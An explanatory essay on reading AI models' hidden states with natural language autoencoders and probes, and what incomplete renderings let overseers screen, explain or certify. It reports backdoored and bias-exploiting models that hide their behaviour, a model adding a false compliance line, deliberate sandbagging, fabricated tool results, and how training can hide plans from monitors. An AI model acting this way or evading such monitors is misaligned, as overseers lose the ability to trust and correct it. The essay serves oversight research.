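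Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it behave differently. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though researchers can detect it by other means. But the trigger might be a phrase that anyone could write down, in which case the problem is the model's access to its own state, not a lack of words. Evidence that some content can't be put into words would have to be information that affects behaviour and stays untranslated despite longer texts, better training and several different kinds of translator, and even that wouldn't rule out a better translator later.

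### A hidden text that researchers could check

Researchers can judge a translation more directly when they know what the model was thinking about. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) created such a case by training a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet. "Sally", for example, becomes "Fnyyl". The model still answered in ordinary English. Reversing the cipher recovers the reasoning exactly, but Fang and Marks tried to recover it from the hidden states alone.

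Fang and Marks asked 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state in which America's first woman in space was born. To answer, the model has to think of Sally Ride and then California. Vocabulary projections from the later layers, especially layer 58, often showed the English word the model was about to write in cipher. Fang and Marks collected the top words, dropped repeats and uncertain readings, and had a small language model turn the rest into normal prose. A larger model compared this prose with the true reasoning and rated it well above transcripts from unrelated questions.

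In one example, the model reasoned in cipher about who was president in 1905. It named Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft, and gave Roosevelt's years in office as 1901 to 1909. The projections from layer 58 contained "Roosevelt" and "Ta", but lost the last digit of every year, leaving "190". They also contained "McKin", presumably for William McKinley, whom the written reasoning never mentioned. This may be an error in the reading, or the projections may have picked up another president named William whom the model briefly considered but didn't write about. Even knowing the text, we can't tell which explanation is right, because the text records only what the model wrote.

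The case is also an easy one because the model had learned to reason in English and then received fairly light training on its own reasoning in cipher, so English words probably remained in its middle layers. Fang and Marks note that a private notation that emerged during reinforcement learning might not map onto English so neatly.

### Applying these tools to latent thoughts

NLAs were built for models that reason in text. All the NLA results above come from such models, so they are indirect evidence about latent reasoners.

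The first thing to change would be the warm start, which pairs each hidden state with a summary of the text up to that point. After a Coconut model has produced four latent thoughts, the text is still just the question, so all four would get the same summary even though their vectors differ. A developer could instead use the written steps that the latent thoughts replaced, but Coconut's training doesn't require a thought to match its step. An NLA trained on those pairs might fluently describe the expected solution regardless of what the model was computing.

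The reconstructor may also need more training, because it starts out as the lower layers of a model that processes text. Those layers produce states typical of text, and a vector that has passed through several latent steps may be quite different. This problem should be smaller for a recurrent-depth model that loops only a few times between words.

Arithmetic would be a good first test because the projections and interventions have already shown what some latent thoughts contain. In the medals problem that Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded, the third latent thought pointed to 17 and the fifth to 39, which is 22 + 17. An NLA description of that model's third thought should therefore include 17. If researchers changed 17 to 18 in the description and steered the model with the difference, the fifth thought should point to 40.

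## What can an overseer do with an incomplete rendering?

Suppose an NLA for a latent reasoner passed the arithmetic test, and its description of the third thought in the medals problem included 17. The description would still leave out much of the vector and probably contain some false claims. How much that matters depends on what the overseer wants the description for.

An overseer looking for leads can use descriptions that are only occasionally right, as long as there is some way to check them. Screening means picking out which of many episodes (single runs of a model on a task) deserve a closer look, and it becomes a lot of work if harmless episodes often look suspicious. To explain one incident, the overseer needs the specific content that caused the behaviour. To certify that nothing is wrong, the overseer needs a rendering that would have shown anything dangerous, so the rendering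 can leave out almost nothing.

### Finding leads

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs could supply leads in an auditing game, in which an automated investigator has to work out what is wrong with a model that researchers have deliberately corrupted. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

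The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the target and, in some runs, use an NLA or other tools. To succeed, it had to show that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models, not just that it added chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools for reading hidden states. In a typical success, the investigator got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then found this described as a known bias of reward models in the NLA's output.

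So the investigator still failed at least 85% of the time. At a 12% success rate, ten independent runs would produce at least one correct report 72% of the time, but usually with eight or nine wrong ones, and someone would have to work out which reports were correct. Ten real runs would probably be less likely to produce a correct report, because they share the same NLA and its blind spots.

The NLA started as a copy of the corrupted model, so its own weights contained traces of the invented study, and its descriptions might draw on those traces as well as on the hidden state. This matters less to someone who only wants a lead than to someone who wants to know what the state contains, because the lead was correct either way. When the investigator could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, it found them almost at once, and the NLA added nothing.

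NLAs have also produced leads in real audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. In one prompt, they mentioned it even before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. Most of the NLA's claims could have been false without affecting this result, because the researchers needed only one theme to lead them to the right data.

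In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) question how much the NLA contributed. They took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, including the Russian replies, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This is good evidence that the causes could be guessed without an NLA. But an overseer with a long list of guesses has to decide which to investigate first, and an NLA could still save time by moving the right one up the list. To measure that, researchers would have to count how many wrong guesses people investigate with and without an NLA.

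### Screening a million episodes

Suppose that a model completes a million episodes, of which 100 are bad. An overseer has a judge, human or automated, read a rendering of each episode and flag those that look suspicious. Using the renderings, the judge flags 60% of the bad episodes and 1% of the others. That makes 60 bad episodes and 9,999 harmless ones, so about one flagged episode in 168 is bad.

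For an episode that passes, the chance that it is bad is

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of all episodes that are bad, $s$ is the share of bad episodes caught and $f$ is the share of harmless ones flagged. Here 40 of the 989,941 clean episodes are bad, or about 1 in 25,000. Before the reading, the chance was 1 in 10,000.

| Bad episodes caught | False alarms | Episodes flagged | Bad among those flagged | Chance that a clean episode is bad |
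|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 10,059 | 1 in 168 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 160 | 3 in 8 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 10,098 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 990,000 |

Cutting false alarms makes the number of flagged episodes manageable but barely raises confidence in the rest. Catching more of the bad episodes raises that confidence but doesn't reduce the number to review. An overseer who can examine 10,000 episodes may be happy with the results in the first row, which include 60 bad episodes that nobody would otherwise have seen.

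A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic for at least one kind of misconduct. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the episodes in which it made up the missing result without saying so. A judge then looked for NLA descriptions that suggested the model knew the result was false, such as "mock license records". The judge flagged about 1% of honest episodes. But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare NLAs.

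Cost is a separate obstacle. An NLA for a large model produces about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so reading 50 states in each of a million episodes would take 25 billion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, the price Karvonen and colleagues give for text from Claude Opus, this would cost about $625,000.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce computation by averaging the hidden states over a stretch of text and describing only the average. For invented results, this worked better than reading single states because the model seemed to represent the fabrication throughout the invented passage. The advantage disappeared when the stretch became longer than that passage. Averaging worked badly for models that had learned to keep a secret word, since the word appeared in the NLA's descriptions mostly at the start of the reply. Averaging therefore tends to lose content that appears only briefly.

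### What more readings can recover

A latent reasoner that thinks for several steps gives an overseer several chances to notice a plan. If each of five steps reveals it with probability 0.4, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-0.4)^5\approx 0.92$$

But if the plan involves a concept the rendering can never express, the chance is zero at every step, so reading more steps does not help.

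The average success rate of a single reading doesn't show which kind of loss an overseer faces. Suppose a single reading reveals 40% of plans on average. If every plan has a 40% chance of showing up at each step, reading five steps reveals about 92% of them. If 40% of plans always show up and the rest never do, reading five steps still reveals only 40%. To distinguish these cases, researchers could plant known plans in a model and read several steps of each. If later readings keep finding plans that earlier ones missed, at least some of the loss is random.

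More readings also mean more false alarms. If each reading has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an overseer who flags any episode with at least one suspicious reading out of five would flag about 49,000 episodes in the screening example, of which 92 are bad. Requiring two suspicious readings catches 66 of the bad episodes with only about 980 false alarms, so one flagged episode in 16 is bad. These figures assume that readings err independently, which would not hold if an NLA repeated the same mistake from step to step. Still, claims that recur in NLA descriptions are more often true, which gives the rule some support.

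The auditing game provides a real example of a loss that repeated readings can't repair. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the target model. Other NLAs, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, often mentioned particular biases, such as the one for chocolate, but never the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. They missed it because of the layer they read, even though the idea is easy to express in English. More readings at that layer would probably not have helped, whereas a reading at an earlier layer did.

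Bazzani and Mossing found the same problem in six of their secret-keeping models, where an NLA revealed the secret word more reliably from early layers than from the layer it was trained on. They built a version that reads 28 layers at once, and it was better at finding these words. So an overseer who keeps getting clean readings learns more by changing the layer or the method than by repeating the reading.

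### Comparing groups of episodes

An overseer can also use an incomplete rendering to find out how common something is, without being right about every episode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to measure how often Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. This matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

Anthropic's researchers chose 50 random positions in each of the model's responses, had an NLA describe the hidden states there, and counted a response if any description referred to a test. They report counting 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test. They counted 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real Claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed training on their data.

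The rate exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned any suspicion. The researchers compared these figures with a rough error rate from internal coding sessions, where the method flagged 2 of 50. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, which makes the flags understandable.

Nobody can check directly whether the model believed it was in a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect this belief. Pushing the hidden states towards a representation of being tested raised the measured rate in all six evaluations they tried, and pushing the other way lowered it. Rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

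These checks make it likely that the descriptions track something about test recognition, but the percentages don't estimate how often the model believes it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the choice of 50 positions is arbitrary. They also counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which may show only that the model recognised a type of problem. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model wrote it down, and even descriptions of the words next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

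A comparison can still work despite such errors if they affect both groups about equally and the behaviour is fairly common. In the screening example, the overseer would flag 1.006% of episodes when 100 in a million are bad and 1% when none are. A tiny mistake about the false-alarm rate would hide that difference.

### Explaining one incident

An overseer investigating a particular failure wants to know what made the model act as it did, and a rendering that gets the general theme right may not be enough. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with ordinary mistakes whose causes they could check by editing the prompt.

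In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made this error in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led the model to treat the inputs as the limits of the range.

Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Opus always saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder (which breaks a hidden state down into labelled features), or a model trained to answer questions about hidden states. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for a second target model and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

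The NLA descriptions almost always included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when an edit changed the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. A reader who sees "parameter names" and "range from 2 to 9" still has to guess how the two are connected.

Karvonen and colleagues offer several explanations. Hidden states may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would have to study the model's weights or trace its computation. Or the information may be there, but current tools don't extract it. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they used NLA descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Scores stopped improving early in training, and reading more layers and positions didn't help.

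The test by Karvonen and colleagues probably understates what NLAs can do in the cases that matter most to an overseer. Every cause was visible in the prompt, so Opus could often work it out by reading. An NLA can add more when the cause is a belief or intention that doesn't appear in the conversation. But those answers are harder to check, and poor results on the checkable cases give little reason to trust them.

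Researchers have combined renderings with other methods. During the audit of Opus 4.6, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

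An incomplete rendering could have missed an earlier plan, so the absence of a plan from the earlier descriptions is weak evidence that there was none. The researchers therefore traced which internal features had influenced the answer and found that the model drew more heavily on its own earlier result than on the tool's. They knew where to look for this causal link from the NLA's output.

### Certifying that nothing is wrong

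An overseer must catch 99% of bad episodes to lower the chance that an episode judged clean is actually bad from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million, as in the last row of the screening table. If readings revealed all of 299 independently planted plans, the overseer could be 95% confident that such readings miss fewer than 1% of plans of that kind.

Researchers plant plans that they can think of and describe, and a text is more likely to express those than plans built on unfamiliar concepts. A perfect score on the planted plans would therefore be little evidence that the text would express the plans an overseer has most reason to fear. Even a complete rendering of the chosen state might not be enough because, as Denamganaï points out, content can influence later behaviour through the states at other positions without passing through the one that an NLA reads.

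Denamganaï suggests a better way to measure what a rendering adds. Researchers could alter a model's internal state while keeping the conversation the same, so that an overseer who saw only the conversation could do no better than chance. If an overseer who also saw the rendering did better, the extra information would have to come from the internal state. Researchers would first need to confirm, without using the rendering, that the change had produced the intended belief or aim.

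### A detector that needs no translation

An overseer who knows what to look for can skip the text and train a narrow detector on the vectors. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tried this on a version of GPT-2 trained by the Coconut method to reason in latent vectors. Its training data came from 12,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning.

Ramjee taught the model to respond to two markers in the prompt. When the prompt contained the arming marker, the model reasoned immorally but still described a moral action, unless the release marker was also present.

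| Markers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Moral actions in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

With only the arming marker, the model's output gives almost no sign that anything is wrong. Ramjee trained a probe to distinguish the latent thoughts produced with both markers from those produced with the release marker alone, then tested whether it could tell prompts with the arming marker from prompts with no marker. The probe was right 89.4% of the time from the first latent thought, compared with 50% by chance, and its accuracy fell steadily to 58.3% at the sixth. Ramjee concludes that the model plans something immoral early and then suppresses it.

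A simpler explanation is that the probe detected traces of the arming marker rather than immoral reasoning. In both comparisons, the marker was present in every case the probe had to detect and absent from the rest, so a probe that recognised only those traces would pass the test. Its accuracy would also fall if the traces faded from one thought to the next. Ramjee avoided this problem for the release marker but not for the arming one. A stronger test would use several arming markers and try the probe on one it had not been trained on, or include a marker that has no effect.

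Ramjee also didn't remove the latent thoughts or swap them between prompts. The model can still refer to the prompt as it writes its answer, so it may have responded to the two markers directly. The experiment still shows that a simple classifier can detect a difference in latent thoughts that doesn't appear in the output, though we don't know whether that difference is a plan.

Even if it were, 89.4% accuracy would be too low for the screening example. If the probe had the same error rate on bad and harmless episodes, it would flag about 106,000 episodes, of which 89 would be bad. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more bad episodes.

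A detector has two advantages over a text rendering. It takes only a small calculation for each state, so an overseer can run it on every step of every episode. Researchers with enough examples of a harmful pattern can also train a detector on them without being able to describe what the examples have in common. This makes a detector the best available way to detect a plan that a rendering can never express.

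But someone has to collect those examples first, and the detector may learn the wrong thing from them. Denamganaï describes earlier work in which probes separated deceptive from honest responses almost perfectly, but partly responded to text that was merely about deception. An overseer can read a rendering without first deciding what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question they could have asked a supervised tool to learn that Opus 4.6 had mistaken an English-speaking user for a Russian.

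The two methods work well together. Researchers can use a rendering to get ideas about what to look for, collect and check examples, and train a detector on them to screen every episode. If the detector flagged 10,059 episodes out of a million, using an NLA to render 50 states from each flagged episode would cost about $6,300, compared with $625,000 for all the episodes.

### When good renderings become the goal

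Training the translator for longer doesn't always make it more useful. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Scores on every evaluation improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs got worse at dating books and at mentioning the technique that Qwen might have used to solve a mathematics problem without writing out the steps, and their scores on the test with misleading hints stayed flat. Their detection of secret words kept improving for most of the training.

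Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the later training replaced information useful to an auditor with information useful for rebuilding the vector. An overseer should therefore choose when to stop training by testing the NLA on the task at hand.

When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the NLA for true claims throughout its training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the text became vaguer. For a notice about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named other universities, while the retrained one described an "academic event or presentation announcement". Adding the reward for only the last 50 rounds made the claims more accurate with little increase in vagueness.

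Rewarding the monitored model for renderings that look harmless would be more dangerous. A blog post, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, warns that this would encourage the model to satisfy the reader of its decoded states, which would make audits less valuable. This could happen even if the model doesn't understand that anyone is watching, because training favours whatever earns the reward, and a model can earn it either by abandoning a bad plan or by representing the plan in a form that the translator doesn't put into words.

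In the example of 100 bad episodes, the reading catches 60. If training on the renderings eliminated exactly those 60 and changed nothing else, the model would be safer, but the reading would catch none of the 40 that remained. An overseer who sees no more true alarms may conclude that the problem is solved. In the worst case, the training hides some of the 60 visible plans instead of eliminating them, so those bad episodes still happen and the overseer no longer has any warning of them.

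The same thing can happen more slowly without direct reward if a developer tries many training methods and keeps the model whose renderings look cleanest. Developers can limit the risk by keeping renderings out of the reward and reserving at least one reading method for final checks.

### Do incomplete renderings justify deploying latent reasoners?

A developer might argue that latent reasoning is acceptable because overseers will be able to read most of it. Latent reasoning does have potential benefits. For example, Ramjee notes that CODI matched written reasoning on a set of school mathematics problems with less than a third of the tokens.

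The argument for keeping reasoning in text builds on Korbak and colleagues' 2025 point that a written chain of thought gives overseers a rare opportunity to look for signs of bad intent. Because a model needs its written steps on hard problems, it can't easily leave out the reasoning that matters. An overseer can read those steps without training a translator that might confabulate. A latent reasoner doesn't have to put any of its intermediate steps into words.

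Defenders of latent reasoning can answer that written reasoning is incomplete too. In the audits of Opus 4.6, the NLA often found signs that the model recognized it was being tested, even though the model never wrote this down. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes another case, from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros or Python scripts, but it used Python anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Its written reasoning didn't mention anyone who might check the work, but an NLA description called the line a "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers".

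The Decoder goes too far in treating this as proof of deliberate deception, because the evidence for the motive comes from a kind of text that often contains false claims. But the false line was visible in the code, and the written reasoning didn't explain it. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found reasoning texts full of oddly used words such as "marinade" and "watchers", which are hard to interpret.

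Another example from that study shows an advantage of reasoning in text. A model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning but submitted only five answers, two of which it had deliberately changed to wrong ones. The Decoder presents this as a growing gap between what models think and what they do. Researchers could see the gap only because the model had written down the correct answers. If it had reasoned in latent thoughts with no rendering, they would have seen a poor test result and been unable to tell whether the model was hiding its ability.

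The weakness of written reasoning is a good reason to read hidden states as well as the text, not instead of it. An NLA works on a model that reasons in text, so an overseer of such a model can use both sources. If the written reasoning reveals 60% of bad plans and the rendering independently reveals 60%, together they reveal 84%. An overseer of a fully latent reasoner has only the rendering, which reveals 60%. In practice, the two sources will often miss the same plans, so the gain would be smaller. Still, dropping the text would improve oversight only if the text were worthless or misleading.

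Defenders still have two serious replies. Written reasoning may become less informative as models learn to do more between words, so its advantage could shrink. Developers could also make latent thoughts easier to read than ordinary hidden states by training the model to keep chosen facts accessible, as Dingeto did with models that produce text. A latent reasoner trained this way might reveal more than 60%.

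Both replies depend on catch rates that researchers haven't measured. The NLA results all come from models that reason in text, and Ramjee's experiment used a small model, a probe and an artificial plan that the probe may not have detected. Before using renderings to justify a latent reasoner, a developer should train two models of similar ability, one that reasons in text and one in latent thoughts, and plant the same hidden plans in both. The text model's overseer would get its written reasoning and renderings of its hidden states, while the latent model's overseer would get only renderings. If the latent model's overseer found clearly fewer plans, the difference would measure how much oversight the developer loses by switching to latent reasoning.
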